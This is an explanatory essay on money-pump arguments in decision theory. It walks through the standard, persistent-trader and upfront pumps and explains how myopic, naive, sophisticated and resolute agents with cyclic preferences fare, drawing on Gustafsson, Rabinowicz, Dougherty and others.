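# Can a series of trades lead a far-sighted agent into a sure loss? Money pumps, foresight and trading AI agents

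## How can trades that each look good add up to a sure loss, and does looking ahead prevent it?

A money pump is a series of trade offers that leads an agent to pay for something it could have kept for free, even though it finds each choice acceptable on its own. Philosophers and economists use money pumps to test preferences. The idea is that if someone's preferences would let a stranger take all their money through trades they were glad to make, something must be wrong with those preferences. An agent in this literature is anything that chooses based on its preferences and beliefs, usually a person but sometimes a firm or a computer program.

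In the best-known example, an agent has cyclic preferences. It prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and it starts with A. A trader offers C in exchange for A, and the agent accepts because it prefers C. The trader then offers B in exchange for C, and the agent accepts because it prefers B. Finally, the trader offers A in exchange for B and a small fee. The agent accepts again because it prefers A to B by more than the fee. It now has A again but has lost the fee, and the trader can repeat the series. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, calls this series the Standard Money Pump.

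### Where cyclic preferences come from

Ordinary ways of comparing things can produce such preferences. Gustafsson's example is a coffee drinker choosing between cups with one, two or three lumps of sugar. The drinker cannot taste the difference between one lump and two, or between two and three, and prefers less sugar when the taste is the same. They therefore prefer one lump to two, and two to three. But they can taste the difference between one lump and three, and they have a sweet tooth, so they prefer three to one. If the cups are labelled A, B and C from least to most sweet, these preferences form the cycle above.

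Weighing several criteria can have the same effect. Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), considers someone who prefers whichever option is better in more respects. In his example, there are a hundred options and a hundred respects. Each option beats the one before it in ninety-nine respects, and the first beats the last by the same margin, so the preferences run in a circle. Cycles can also arise without counting respects. Rabinowicz retells George Schumm's example of three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a blue and a green ball. Between any two boxes, the buyer can tell the shades apart in only one colour, and prefers the box with the nicer shade in that colour. The buyer is following a rule that hardly anyone would dispute, which is to prefer one thing to another if it is better in some respect and just as good in all the others. Yet the preferences can form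 a cycle if the red balls settle one comparison, the blue balls another and the green balls the last.

The first published money pump is about academic jobs. Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955), in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, credit the idea to Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation. Their Mr. S. can be a full professor at $5,000, an associate professor at $5,500 or an assistant professor at $6,000. He prefers the higher rank when the salaries differ by $500, but he prefers being an assistant professor to being a full professor because the extra $1,000 outweighs the prestige. The department head lets him move from assistant to associate professor for a small payment, then to full professor for another $25. The department head then offers to arrange a move to assistant professor, which Mr. S. prefers and which is the job he started with. The name "money pump" came ten years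 later, in a paper by Edwards, Lindman and Phillips.

Davidson and colleagues' main argument in 1955, separate from the bribes, was that a rational choice picks an option to which the chooser prefers no other. Mr. S. has no such option, because whichever job he picks, he prefers another. Gustafsson doubts that they even meant to show Mr. S. paying for what he could have kept. The distinction matters because foresight may save Mr. S. his money, but it cannot give him a job he prefers to both of the others. Rabinowicz also disputes the 1955 argument. In his view, a preference between two options concerns which to choose when only those two are available, and an option that is less preferred in one such comparison may still be a defensible choice from a larger set. He calls a cycle benign if some choice from the whole set is defensible, and vicious if none is.

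### What counts as a sure loss

An agent could escape every pump by refusing ever to pay for anything, so the argument needs an assumption about the fee. Gustafsson assumes that a preference always has some margin: if the agent prefers A to B, there is some cost, perhaps a tiny one, at which it would still rather have A. An option exactly like A except for a small certain cost is a *souring* of A, written A−. If X ≻ Y means that the agent prefers X to Y, the preferences in the pump run

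C ≻ A ≻ A− ≻ B ≻ C.

The agent presumably also prefers C to A−, since it prefers C even to A without a fee. The fee can be anything the agent cares about. It need not be money, and an agent with no interest in money does nothing foolish by giving it away. Some agents may care only about things that come in whole units, and find even one unit too much to give up in a trade. For them, Gustafsson replaces the fee with a small chance of losing one unit. The trader then profits only some of the time, but still risks nothing.

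With the fee included, we can define a *sure loss* exactly. An agent suffers one if, whatever happens, it ends up worse off by its own preferences than it would have under another course of choices that was open to it throughout. The coffee drinker who finishes with A− could have had A by turning down the first offer.

A Dutch book produces a sure loss from an agent's beliefs instead of its preferences. It is a set of bets that are each acceptable at the agent's own odds but together lose money whatever happens. Suppose an agent is 60% confident that it will rain tomorrow and also 60% confident that it will not. It will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, because it values that ticket at 0.6 × $1, and another 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it stays dry. The two tickets cost $1.20 and return exactly $1 in either case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch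 Book Arguments* explains that each bet in such a set has an expected value of zero by the agent's own odds, and that the loss appears only when the bets are added together.

Dutch books and money pumps differ in practice in whether the agent can find the loss by adding up the offers beforehand. When the counterparty, meaning whoever is on the other side of the bets, offers them all at once, the agent can add them up and decline the set, even if it thinks each bet is fair by itself. Rabinowicz, following Frederic Schick, therefore finds simultaneous Dutch books "not very bothersome" for the agents they target. A money pump spreads its offers over time. To know what accepting the first trade will cost, the agent has to know what it will do when the next offer arrives, which it can't work out by adding up the offers.

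Sure losses also differ from losses on average. A lottery ticket that costs $1 and has a 1 in 20 chance of paying $10 loses its buyer 50 cents on average, but the buyer may win. With a sure loss, the agent loses whatever happens. That doesn't make a sure loss worse. Hájek points out in *Dutch Book Arguments* that anyone would do better to lose a penny for certain than to take a 0.999 chance of losing a million dollars. A sure loss is special because the fault lies in the agent's own attitudes, and the agent could in principle discover it by reasoning about them, without learning anything new about the world. There are exceptions, since some bets lose in every possible circumstance even though the person who takes them is not at fault. One of Hájek's examples is a bet that water is not H₂O, because one can reasonably be less than certain of the chemistry.

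A bettor can also lose money by knowing less than the counterparty. Someone who has already heard the result of a horse race can take money from anyone who hasn't. Hájek observes that this is not a loss "come what may", because the same bets would have paid off if another horse had won. The loss shows that the bettor lacked information, but it doesn't show a flaw in how the bettor's beliefs fit together.

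### A fair test

The loss in a money pump can also depend on the agent's ignorance, though this is less obvious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes Alex, who has cyclic preferences over three types of computer, owns one of them and has $100 to spend. Three times someone offers Alex a preferred type for one dollar, and after the third trade Alex has the original type of computer and $97. The entry specifies that Alex did not anticipate the offers. Someone who pays a dollar for a preferred computer, not knowing that two more offers will follow, has made no obvious mistake, so the loss may be due to Alex's ignorance of the later offers rather than to the cyclic preferences.

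For this reason, writers on both sides of the debate now require that the exploiter know nothing about the coming offers that the agent does not know. Rabinowicz points out that an opponent who knows more than we do can hurt us however rational we are. A pragmatic argument against a set of preferences must therefore show that they harm the agent given the information the agent itself has. In practice, the agent learns the whole arrangement before the first offer, including the order of the trades, the fee and what will follow a refusal. Gustafsson mentions a slightly different condition from Briggs, for whom the exploiter's knowledge matters less than whether the exploiter behaves as the agent expects. Either condition rules out Alex's case.

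The test also holds the agent's preferences fixed from the first offer to the last. Several critics have objected that a sensible person might revise a cyclic preference on seeing where it leads. Gustafsson agrees that revising it would not be irrational, but he thinks these critics concede his point, because an agent that has to give up its cyclic preferences to keep its money has not shown that they were harmless.

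Finally, the test is informative only if agents without the suspected fault can pass it. Hájek illustrates this by noting that people who break the rules of probability will eventually die, which is no reason to follow the rules, since people who follow them die too. For Dutch books, John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved in 1955 that if an agent's betting prices obey the probability axioms, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees it a loss. The argument for the standard pump is simpler. An agent that can rank its options from best to worst, and trades only for what it prefers, moves up its ranking with every trade, so three trades cannot leave it lower than where it started.

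### Three ways of facing the same offers

Suppose now that the agent knows everything the trader knows. What it does still depends on how it uses that knowledge. The offers can be drawn as a *decision tree*, a diagram with a node for every choice the agent may face and a branch for each option at that node. The standard pump has three nodes. At the first, the agent can refuse and keep A, or accept C and move to the second. There it can refuse and keep C, or accept B and move to the third, where it either keeps B or pays to return to A. The agent can therefore end up with A, C, B or A−.

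A *myopic* agent judges each offer as if it were its last choice. It prefers C to A, B to C and A− to B, so it accepts all three trades and finishes with A−. Telling it the full sequence in advance doesn't change its choices, because it ignores future offers when choosing.

A *naive* agent does look at the whole tree. It decides which of the final holdings it could reach would be best and starts on a plan that leads there, without asking whether it will later keep to the plan. The usual rule is to pick a holding only if the agent prefers no other available holding to it. With cyclic preferences, this rule excludes all four holdings, because the agent prefers C to A, B to C, and A to both B and A−. Davidson and colleagues raised this difficulty about Mr. S.

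Gustafsson therefore tries a more forgiving rule, which excludes an option only if some rival beats it and also beats everything it beats. The rule excludes A−, because A beats both A− and B, the only option that A− beats. The other three survive. C beats A, for example, but A survives because it beats B and C does not. The naive agent may therefore plan to end up with B by accepting two trades and then refusing an offer of A−. Once it owns B, however, A is no longer available, and only A had excluded A−. The agent prefers A− to B, so it accepts the offer and pays.

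The same rule would also have let the agent aim for A, in which case it would have declined the first offer and lost nothing. Had it aimed for C, it would have accepted one trade and then chosen again among C, B and A−. These three also form a cycle, and with A gone the rule excludes none of them, so the agent might stop at C or might keep trading and pay. The naive agent can therefore lose money, but nothing forces it to. It can lose even though it knows as much as the trader, because it does not forecast its own behaviour. Equal knowledge alone therefore does not protect an agent with cyclic preferences.

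The *sophisticated* agent predicts its own later choices and chooses now in light of those predictions. It does this by *backward induction*, which solves a series of choices from the last one back to the first. In *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) apply this method to the agent as follows.

1. At the last node the choice is between A− and B. The agent prefers A−, so it predicts that it would pay.
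2. At the middle node, accepting B therefore really means ending with A−, and refusing means keeping C. The agent prefers C to A−, so it would refuse.
3. At the first node, accepting C therefore means ending with C, and refusing means keeping A. The agent prefers C, so it accepts.

It makes one trade and stops, having paid nothing. The table compares the three agents and shows the naive agent on its unlucky path.

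| Offer | Myopic agent | Naive agent that plans to get B | Sophisticated agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| C for A | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| B for C | accepts | accepts | refuses |
| A− for B | accepts | accepts, against its plan | never receives the offer |
| Final holding | A− | A− | C |

The sophisticated agent turns down B, although it prefers B to C, because it correctly expects that it would not stop at B. This reasoning assumes that what the agent should do at each node depends only on what it can still reach, so an earlier plan has no weight of its own. A *resolute* agent rejects that assumption. It adopts a plan and carries it out even when its preferences at a later step favour abandoning the plan.

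The result does not depend on the exact preference between C and A−. Rabinowicz checks the other possibility in his own version of the pump, where every trade carries a fee. In the coffee example, this is a drinker who prefers three lumps to one, but by so little that it would choose one lump with a fee over three lumps for free. The drinker predicts that it would accept both later trades and finish with A−, so it compares A− with A at the first node, refuses the trade, and keeps A.

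### Why one refusal is enough

Schick had made the point informally in 1986, arguing that someone who sees what is in store may reject an offer and so stop the pump. As Rabinowicz quotes him, "He need not act as if he wore blinders." Edward McClennen's 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* also held that money pumps work only against myopic choosers. McClennen was a leading critic of backward induction and recommended resolute choice instead, yet he granted that the sophisticated chooser "manages to avoid being pumped". Rabinowicz, who argued the same way in 1995, calls this the modern view, in contrast to the orthodox view that agents with cyclic preferences are open to exploitation and therefore irrational.

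In the standard pump, an agent that thinks ahead at every node would refuse the second trade. It therefore has no reason to refuse the first, which leaves it with something it prefers to A. Schick's prudent agent would be making a bad forecast if it refused the first trade because it expected to accept the second and third as well and end up with A minus a fee.

Rabinowicz's general argument applies to pumps of any length, with any number of options in the cycle, as many rounds as the trader likes, and a small fee for every trade. It assumes that a refusal ends the offers and that the agent correctly predicts its own later choices. If the agent refuses the first offer, it keeps what it had. The agent can also predict what it will end up with if it accepts, so it accepts only if it prefers that to what it has now. Since the prediction is correct, that is what it gets. Either way, it never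 finishes with something it likes less than what it started with.

The argument holds for any stable preferences, however disorderly, not just cyclic ones. It relies only on the first node, where the agent can compare what it holds now with what it would actually end up with if it traded.

Rabinowicz also shows that the sophisticated agent stops trading before it completes one round of the cycle. If it completed a round or more, it would finish with an option it had already held during the first round, when it had paid fewer fees. An agent that foresees the end of the series would have refused to trade at that earlier point and kept the option at the lower price. A trader with three options who plans a hundred rounds, or three hundred trades, can therefore expect at most two trades.

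For a cycle of three, we can work out exactly what the agent does. Suppose the trader charges one cent per trade and adds a fourth offer to the standard series, so that the holdings run A, C, B, A, C. Suppose also that the agent's preferences are strong enough that a few cents never reverse them.

- At the fourth offer the agent would swap A for C.
- At the third it would refuse, since accepting A would lead on to C, and it prefers the B in its hand to C.
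- At the second it would swap C for B, expecting to stop there.
- At the first it compares A with B, prefers A, and refuses.

With three offers, then, the agent pays one cent for C, which it prefers to A even at that price, and with four it does not trade at all. This pattern continues, with one trade when the number of offers is odd and none when it is even. It is strange that what the agent ends up owning depends on the number of offers, which has nothing to do with how good the options are, but this is not a sure loss.

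A well-known objection to backward induction is that the agent must assume it would choose rationally even at nodes it could reach only by making a mistake, although one mistake may be a reason to expect more. Rabinowicz argues that this objection doesn't apply to the short pump, because only the last of its three nodes comes after a mistaken move, and the agent can choose there without predicting any later choices. The objection does apply to longer pumps, though he thinks an agent with a firm habit of backward induction could treat a few past mistakes as isolated errors.

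The condition about refusals is harder to drop. In every series so far, the trader leaves after one refusal, so the agent can keep what it has. A persistent exploiter is a counterparty that repeats an offer after the agent has refused it. Against such a counterparty, the agent can no longer secure A by turning down the first offer, so the proof fails at its first step.

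## Can an agent that foresees all its later choices still be made to pay?

A trader who comes back after a refusal may be able to make an agent with cyclic preferences pay, even if the agent has foresight. Rabinowicz published a new pump that works this way in 2000. The agent knows every offer in advance and predicts its own choices correctly, yet it still pays for something it could have kept for free.

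### A trader who repeats refused offers

The trader makes exactly three offers, and each depends on what the agent holds. If the agent holds A, the trader offers C, if it holds C, the trader offers B, and if it holds B, the trader offers A−. An agent that refuses therefore gets the same offer again at the next stage. The agent's preferences are the same as in the standard pump. Rabinowicz charged a fee for every trade, so his agent loses three fees. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz simplify the pump by charging only for the return to A, and the steps below follow their version.

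1. At the third stage no more offers will follow, so the agent takes whatever it prefers. It would swap A for C, C for B, or B for A−. Whatever it holds, it trades.
2. At the second stage, the agent holds C if it accepted the first offer. Accepting B would then lead to A−, while refusing would mean getting the offer of B again and accepting it. It prefers A− to B, so it accepts now. If it refused the first offer, it still holds A. Accepting C would then lead to B, while refusing would lead to C one stage later. It prefers B to C, so it accepts in this case too.
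3. At the first stage, accepting therefore leads to A− and refusing leads to B. The agent prefers A− to B, so it accepts.

The agent makes all three trades and finishes with A−, although it would have kept A by refusing all three. It can see this, but it also sees that it would not refuse three times, because at the last stage it would swap A for C. A refusal here only uses up one of the three offers, whereas in the standard pump it settled what the agent would own. An agent that refuses once will make two trades instead of three and end up with B.

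Rabinowicz proves that the same thing happens with a cycle of any length and any number of rounds. The trader offers the options in the order x₁ to xₙ. The agent prefers each option to the one before it, and prefers x₁ to xₙ. It pays a fee ε for each trade. At the last stage the agent trades, because it prefers the trader's offer and no further offers will follow.

Now take any earlier stage. Suppose the agent has made k trades so far, that m stages will follow this one, and that it would trade at all m of them whatever it does now. If it refuses, it will make m more trades and end up with some option xᵢ, having paid k + m fees. If it accepts, it will make one trade more and end up with the next option in the cycle, having paid one fee more. It accepts because

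xᵢ₊₁ − (k + m + 1)ε ≻ xᵢ − (k + m)ε,

where x₁ follows xₙ. The agent therefore trades at this stage too, and the same reasoning applies to the stage before it, all the way back to the first.

The proof assumes that one more fee never reverses a preference, however many fees the agent has already paid. With a one-cent fee and a hundred rounds of a three-option cycle, the agent makes three hundred trades and loses $3. If the trader left after a refusal, the agent would make at most two trades. The assumption is easy to grant for a loss of $3, but harder when the trader wants everything the agent has, because money may matter more to the agent as it runs out. If so, the proof covers only as many trades as the agent can pay for without a fee reversing one of its preferences.

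The trader also has to stop after a whole number of rounds. If there were four offers instead of three, the agent would trade four times, pay four fees and finish with C. This is still a sure loss, because it could have had C for one fee, but the agent may well prefer C, even after four fees, to the A it started with.

The trader in this pump only ever lets the agent choose between two options at a time. It therefore doesn't matter whether the cycle is benign in Rabinowicz's sense, meaning that the agent could make a defensible choice if it saw all the options together.

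### What the agent expects of itself after a mistake

To decide about the first offer, the agent has to predict what it would do after refusing. According to backward induction, refusing would be a mistake, so the agent must assume that it would still choose rationally after an irrational choice.

Rabinowicz, in *Grappling With the Centipede* (1998), distinguishes two assumptions of backward induction that its critics reject. The first is that players would act rationally at every node the game could in principle reach, and the second is that they would stay confident in everyone's future rationality even at nodes that only irrational play could reach. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz add that irrational actions might corrupt the agent and become a bad habit. In that case, someone analysing the decisions from outside has reason to doubt the agent's future rationality too.

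Rabinowicz had observed that this objection does not affect the standard pump, where only the last choice comes after a mistake. In *A Deluxe Money Pump* (2014), Dougherty misreads that remark as being about the pump with the persistent trader and accuses Rabinowicz of a slip. Dougherty is right, though, that the objection affects that pump. An agent that has refused the first offer there has made a mistake and still has two choices ahead of it, so it has some evidence against its own rationality when it needs to predict what it will do next.

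Rabinowicz answers that a firmly committed agent could dismiss its past mistakes as isolated, but this holds only if the series is not too long. Dougherty replies that even in a short series, agents who are less sure of themselves may be unable to dismiss a single mistake. He also thinks the problem arises before the agent has done anything, because it has to predict what it would do if it had refused twice in a row. It could reasonably think that two irrational refusals would be unlikely to be a coincidence and would suggest a tendency to refuse again.

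Gustafsson shows how doubts of this kind can stop the pump. Suppose the agent predicts that if it accepted C, it would then foolishly refuse B twice and be left with C. It also predicts that if it refused C at first, it would choose sensibly afterwards and end up with B. It prefers B to C, so it should refuse the first offer. The agent's predictions are consistent with each other, and they include foolish refusals only after it has already acted irrationally by accepting C. The agent ends up with B, which it likes less than the A it started with, but it pays no fee.

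To rule out these predictions, we would have to require a rational agent to trust itself even after acting irrationally, which Gustafsson finds implausible. The persistent trader therefore defeats an agent that uses backward induction without reservations, but not one that is rational in every other respect and has reasonable doubts about how it would behave after a mistake.

### Offers worth accepting whatever comes next

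Dougherty tries to avoid the dispute with a pump in which the agent does not need to predict its own choices. His character Jones has a pint each of vanilla, strawberry and chocolate ice cream. However much ice cream she has, she prefers a pint of strawberry to a pint of vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate. A seller will offer her three trades, each regardless of whether she accepts the others. She can pay a small fee to swap vanilla for strawberry, then strawberry for chocolate, then chocolate for vanilla.

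Her three decisions can combine in eight ways, which form four pairs. The two combinations in each pair differ only in whether she accepts the first trade. In every pair, she prefers the result of accepting, which leaves her with one more pint of strawberry, one fewer pint of vanilla and slightly less money. For example, if she is going to make the other two trades, refusing the first leaves her with two pints of vanilla and one of chocolate. Accepting it leaves her with one pint each of vanilla, chocolate and strawberry, after paying the fee.

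The same comparison works for the other two trades. Accepting each trade is better for her whatever she does about the others, so decision theorists say that accepting *dominates* refusing. But if she accepts all three, she has paid to own what she owned before.

This pump works on fewer agents than Rabinowicz's. It works only if the goods come in units and the agent's preferences stay the same however many units she has. Dougherty gives the example of Smith, who has cyclic preferences about single pints but ranks the flavours consistently once she has at least two. The pump does not work on her, although he thinks her preferences are just as irrational. It would not work on Mr. S. either, since he cannot hold all the academic jobs at once.

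Dominance reasoning also assumes that each choice has no causal effect on the others. Suppose refusing the first trade would cause Jones to refuse the other two, and accepting it would cause her to accept them. She would then be choosing between keeping what she has and paying without getting anything in return, so she should refuse. Dougherty thinks we can rule this out if she chooses only on the basis of her preferences and her choices don't change them.

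Gustafsson and Rabinowicz disagree. They argue that a choice now might damage Jones's rationality later, and an irrational Jones might perversely refuse a trade because she prefers to accept it. This revives the worry about irrational behaviour that Dougherty wanted to avoid. But Jones could not rely on such effects to protect her. Rabinowicz points out in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind* (2014) that they could just as easily work against an agent, with one acceptance causing the next.

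John Cantwell proposed another setup that does not use backward induction, which Gustafsson and Rabinowicz also discuss. The agent first picks which of three final choices to face: A− or B, B− or C, or C− or A. In each, it prefers the option with the fee, so it always pays for something it could have had for free with a different first pick. This is a sure loss but not a money pump, because the agent may finish with something it prefers to what it started with, and the trader may have to give up something valuable to collect the fee.

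### Series that end when the agent does what it should

Rabinowicz's own solution, in *Grappling With the Centipede*, was to defend backward induction (BI) only for decision trees he calls *BI-terminating*, in which the move that BI prescribes at each node ends the series. The pump with the persistent trader isn't BI-terminating, because accepting the first or second offer leads to another offer.

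In *A centipede for intransitive preferrers*, Rabinowicz (2001) presents a tree of this kind in which an agent with cyclic preferences defeats itself. The agent starts with A and can trade it for B, then B for C, then C for A+, which is A plus some money. Refusing any trade ends the series. The agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C even to A+.

Working backwards, the agent would refuse to give up C for A+. It would therefore refuse to give up B for C, so it refuses the first trade and keeps A. Accepting all three trades would have left it with A and the extra money. The name comes from the centipede game, in which backward induction implies that the first player should stop immediately, even though both players would gain by continuing.

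The agent in the centipede misses a benefit but doesn't pay anyone, so nobody exploits it. In 2001 Rabinowicz still held that exploiting an agent with cyclic preferences would require a tree that isn't BI-terminating, and he said much the same in 2014. He and Gustafsson showed in 2020 that this was wrong.

### Paying first

In their *upfront* pump, the agent makes a payment at the beginning instead of missing a benefit at the end, as it does in the centipede. The agent holds A, and the trader first offers A− for it, so accepting would mean giving away money. If the agent refuses, the trader offers B for A, and if it refuses again, C for A. The series ends as soon as the agent accepts an offer. The sophisticated agent reasons as follows.

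1. If the trader offered C, the agent would accept, since it prefers C to A.
2. If the trader offered B, the agent would be choosing between B now and C later. It prefers B, so it would accept.
3. At the first offer, it is therefore choosing between A− now and B later. It prefers A−, so it pays.

In effect, the agent pays the trader to go away, because it knows that it would otherwise give up A for B. The trader gives nothing in return. This works only if the agent believes that the trader would really offer B and C. If it thought the trader would leave after a refusal, it would refuse and keep A. The same design works for longer cycles. The trader first offers to let the agent keep its current option for a fee, then offers the other options one by one, in order of preference around the cycle. Gustafsson notes that Moulin described a similar construction in voting theory in 1983.

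By backward induction, the agent should accept at every node, and accepting at any node ends the series, so the tree is BI-terminating. The result therefore needs no assumption about how the agent would behave after a mistake. We need only assume that an agent that has made no irrational choice so far is still rational, and believes it will stay rational at any point it can reach by rational choices. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz argue by contradiction.

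1. Suppose the agent could reach the offer of C without making an irrational choice. When it was considering B, it would then expect to choose rationally at the next offer and take C. It prefers B to C, so refusing B would be irrational. But refusing B is the only way to reach the offer of C, which contradicts the supposition.
2. Suppose next that the agent could reach the offer of B without making an irrational choice, which means that refusing A− is rational. The agent would still be rational at that point, and the first step shows that it could not rationally refuse B, so it would take B. At the first offer it expects this, and so it compares A− with B. It prefers A−, so refusing A− is irrational, which again contradicts the supposition.
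3. Refusing A− is therefore irrational.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz argue that we can consistently suppose paying to be rational, so the agent need not be left without a rational choice. Paying is clearly rational if the agent expects to take B after refusing, and it may well expect that.

This argument doesn't work for the pump with the persistent trader. To use it there, we would suppose that refusing the first offer is rational and try to derive a contradiction. Refusing leads to B, so we would have to show that accepting leads to A−, which the agent prefers. But if only refusing is rational, then accepting is a mistake, and we can't infer from the weaker assumption what the agent would do after a mistake. The agent might end up with C, as in Gustafsson's example. The upfront pump therefore answers the usual objection to backward induction, and of the pumps described so far it is the strongest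 evidence that foresight does not protect agents with cyclic preferences.

### A million dollars in one payment

The trader can make the loss as large as the agent's money allows. In what Gustafsson and Rabinowicz call the Ruinous Upfront Money Pump, the agent again starts with A. The trader first offers to let it keep A for $1,000,000.02. The trader lowers the price by one cent after each refusal and cycles through B, C and A until it offers C for one cent. An agent that refused all 100,000,002 offers would keep A for free.

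The agent accepts the first offer. At the last offer, it would rather have C for one cent than A for nothing. At the offer before that, it would rather have B for two cents than C for one, and before that, A for three cents than B for two. It prefers every offer to the next one, so it takes the first and pays over a million dollars for something it already owns.

This assumes that the agent still prefers A to B, B to C and C to A when the preferred option costs one cent more, however much the two options cost. The agent only has to make a long chain of comparisons between options whose prices differ by a cent, and never has to prefer A at a million dollars to A for free.

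Many people would not keep such preferences if they were a million dollars poorer. A coffee drinker who prefers one lump of sugar to two might stop caring about sugar after losing far less. But if the agent's preferences hold for prices up to $50, the trader can start the series with A for $49.98 and collect that amount.

Gustafsson notes that Burros complained in 1974 that money pumps may cost their victims only negligible amounts. Schick answered that any payment for something the agent could have kept is enough for the argument. On this view, the ruinous version of the pump makes the loss more vivid but doesn't strengthen the case against cyclic preferences. It does matter for estimating how much an agent with such preferences could lose.

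### Who pays in which pump

The upfront pump doesn't work on a myopic agent. The agent refuses A− and B because it prefers A to both. When the trader offers C, the agent accepts because it prefers C to A. It gets something it likes better without paying, because it never considers what it will do next.

The table shows what each kind of agent can finish with in the single-fee versions of the three pumps. The naive agent again follows the forgiving rule that Gustafsson adopts. That rule often permits several plans, so the naive agent can finish in more than one way.

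| Pump | Myopic agent | Naive agent | Sophisticated agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: a refusal ends the series | A− | A, C or A− | C |
| Persistent trader: refused offers return | A− | B, C or A− | A− |
| Upfront: an acceptance ends the series | C | B or C | A− |

The naive agent never pays in the upfront pump, because the rule excludes A− while A is still available. But it cannot keep A either, because even if it plans to refuse every trade, it will abandon the plan when the trader offers C. A naive agent that plans to keep A also ends up with C when it faces the persistent trader.

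None of the three ways of choosing is safe in all three pumps. Looking ahead protects the agent in the standard pump but costs it money in the upfront pump, where the myopic agent does better. Although the upfront pump has the better proof, repeating refused offers works on more kinds of agent, since it takes money from both the myopic and the sophisticated agent. A trader who doesn't know how the agent chooses would therefore do best to repeat refused offers. If the trader used the upfront pump on a myopic agent, the trader would end up with A instead of C and collect no fee.

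### Is it a different outcome to pay for what one could have kept?

Schick suggested a way for the agent to escape, and Paul Anand later made much the same point. The agent prefers A− to B, but it may also dislike being exploited, so it could prefer B to "A− when I could have kept A". An agent with this preference would refuse the first offer in the upfront pump, and the trader would get no fee.

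Gustafsson first responds that this kind of defence could make any series of choices look consistent. If we can describe outcomes as finely as we like, we can always find some difference between them and say that the agent cares about it. We therefore need a rule for when two descriptions are of different outcomes. He proposes that they are of the same outcome exactly when rationality requires the agent to be indifferent between them. The dispute is then about whether a rational agent may care that it could have kept A.

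Gustafsson thinks the agent may not let a missed chance affect its choice. When the agent in the standard pump considers the last trade, it holds B and can no longer get A for free. The missed chance is a *sunk cost*, a loss that nothing the agent does now can undo, so it should choose between A− and B on their merits.

This is less clear in the upfront pump, because the agent still has A when it decides whether to pay. Gustafsson replies that the agent knows it will not keep A. Once it had refused the first offer, it could no longer be exploited, so its dislike of exploitation would not affect its later choices, and it would take B. Since it will lose the chance to keep A for free either way, he thinks it should already treat that chance as lost.

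Here Gustafsson's argument is weaker than an ordinary appeal to sunk costs. The agent treats its own future choice as a fixed fact, although it will make that choice itself. Many people would also accept a worse outcome to avoid paying someone for nothing, and this isn't obviously irrational. When Gustafsson rejects a similar preference for sticking to one's plans, he acknowledges that ruling out such preferences goes beyond a purely formal theory of choice. Someone who thinks that rationality governs only how preferences fit together, not what they are about, can reasonably reject his conclusion.

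The agent avoids exploitation by refusing to pay, but it then swaps A for B at the next offer. If it didn't dislike being exploited, it would have preferred to pay the fee and keep A.

### Was keeping A ever possible?

Another defence of the agent is that it never had the option of keeping A for free. Keeping A would take three refusals in the upfront pump, and when the agent considers the first offer, it cannot ensure that it will refuse the third. It can only take A− now or end up with B, and it chooses the one it prefers.

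Gustafsson agrees that paying at the first offer seems rational given the agent's preferences, but he objects to the preferences themselves. The only reason the agent can secure A− but not A is that it would prefer C to A when the last offer came. Nothing outside the agent prevents it from refusing three times, and an agent that ranked A above the other options would do so and keep its money.

Brian Hedden has defended agents like this by comparing them to the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each of the two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Hedden argues that since rational players can fail in this way, a similar failure among the successive stages of one agent need not be irrational.

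Gustafsson replies that the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma have different preferences, while the stages of this agent all have the same ones. Each stage also knows what the earlier ones chose, so one would expect them to cooperate easily. They fail because their shared preferences don't put any option first. Those preferences favour C over A at the last offer, B over C at the second, and A− over B at the first. This supports Gustafsson's view that the cycle itself keeps the agent from getting A.

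Rabinowicz gives another condition in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*. He argues that an agent that can calculate and wants to be better off is exploitable only if it decides on each offer separately, as it arrives. If it could decide on the whole series at once, it would not choose to pay, since refusing every offer would leave it with the same option and more money. The cycle explains why the agent would abandon a plan to keep A, but it can do so only because it decides again at every offer.

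## Would keeping to a plan prevent the loss?

The agent in the upfront pump pays because it expects to abandon any plan to keep A. If it could count on itself to carry out such a plan, it would have no reason to pay. McClennen's remedy is resolute choice, which means keeping to the plan even when the agent later prefers to abandon it. The philosophers David Gauthier and Lara Buchak have defended similar policies.

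### Three plans that cost nothing

In the upfront pump, the trader offers A−, then B, then C in exchange for A, and leaves as soon as the agent accepts something. A resolute agent, as Rabinowicz describes it, considers every holding it could reach, picks one that it judges worth choosing from the whole set, and then follows the path that leads there. Under the forgiving rule that Gustafsson uses for naive agents, it could pick A, B or C, but not A−, so it would pay no fee.

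Each of these plans conflicts with the agent's preferences at one of the offers. We find the conflict by comparing, at each offer, what the agent would get by keeping to the plan with what it would get by leaving it.

| Plan | What the agent does | Where the plan conflicts with its preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Keep A | refuses all three offers | third offer: it prefers C to A |
| Get C | refuses A− and B, accepts C | second offer: it prefers B to C |
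| Get B | refuses A−, accepts B | first offer: it prefers A− to B |
| Pay | accepts A− | nowhere, since refusing would lead to B |

The plan to get C even leaves the agent with something it prefers to A, and it pays nothing. But every plan except the plan to pay requires the agent to act against a preference at some point, so the sophisticated agent pays.

Resolute choice also needs at least one holding that is worth choosing from the whole set. If the cycle is vicious in Rabinowicz's sense, no holding meets this condition, so the agent has no plan to adopt. McClennen avoids this problem by assuming that every set of options contains a defensible choice.

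### Should earlier choices matter?

Suppose the agent has planned to keep A and has refused the first two offers. It can now have A or C, and it prefers C. A sophisticated agent takes C because it follows a principle that Gustafsson calls *Decision-Tree Separability*: whether a choice is rational depends only on the parts of the decision tree that the agent can still reach. Under this principle, earlier choices, even if the agent remembers them, matter only if they affect what it can now get. A resolute agent rejects the principle and refuses C because of the plan it made two offers earlier.

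Gustafsson defends the principle by arguing that an outcome's description should include everything the agent cares about. If the agent still prefers C when all of that is included, then by refusing C it gives up something it wants more for something it wants less.

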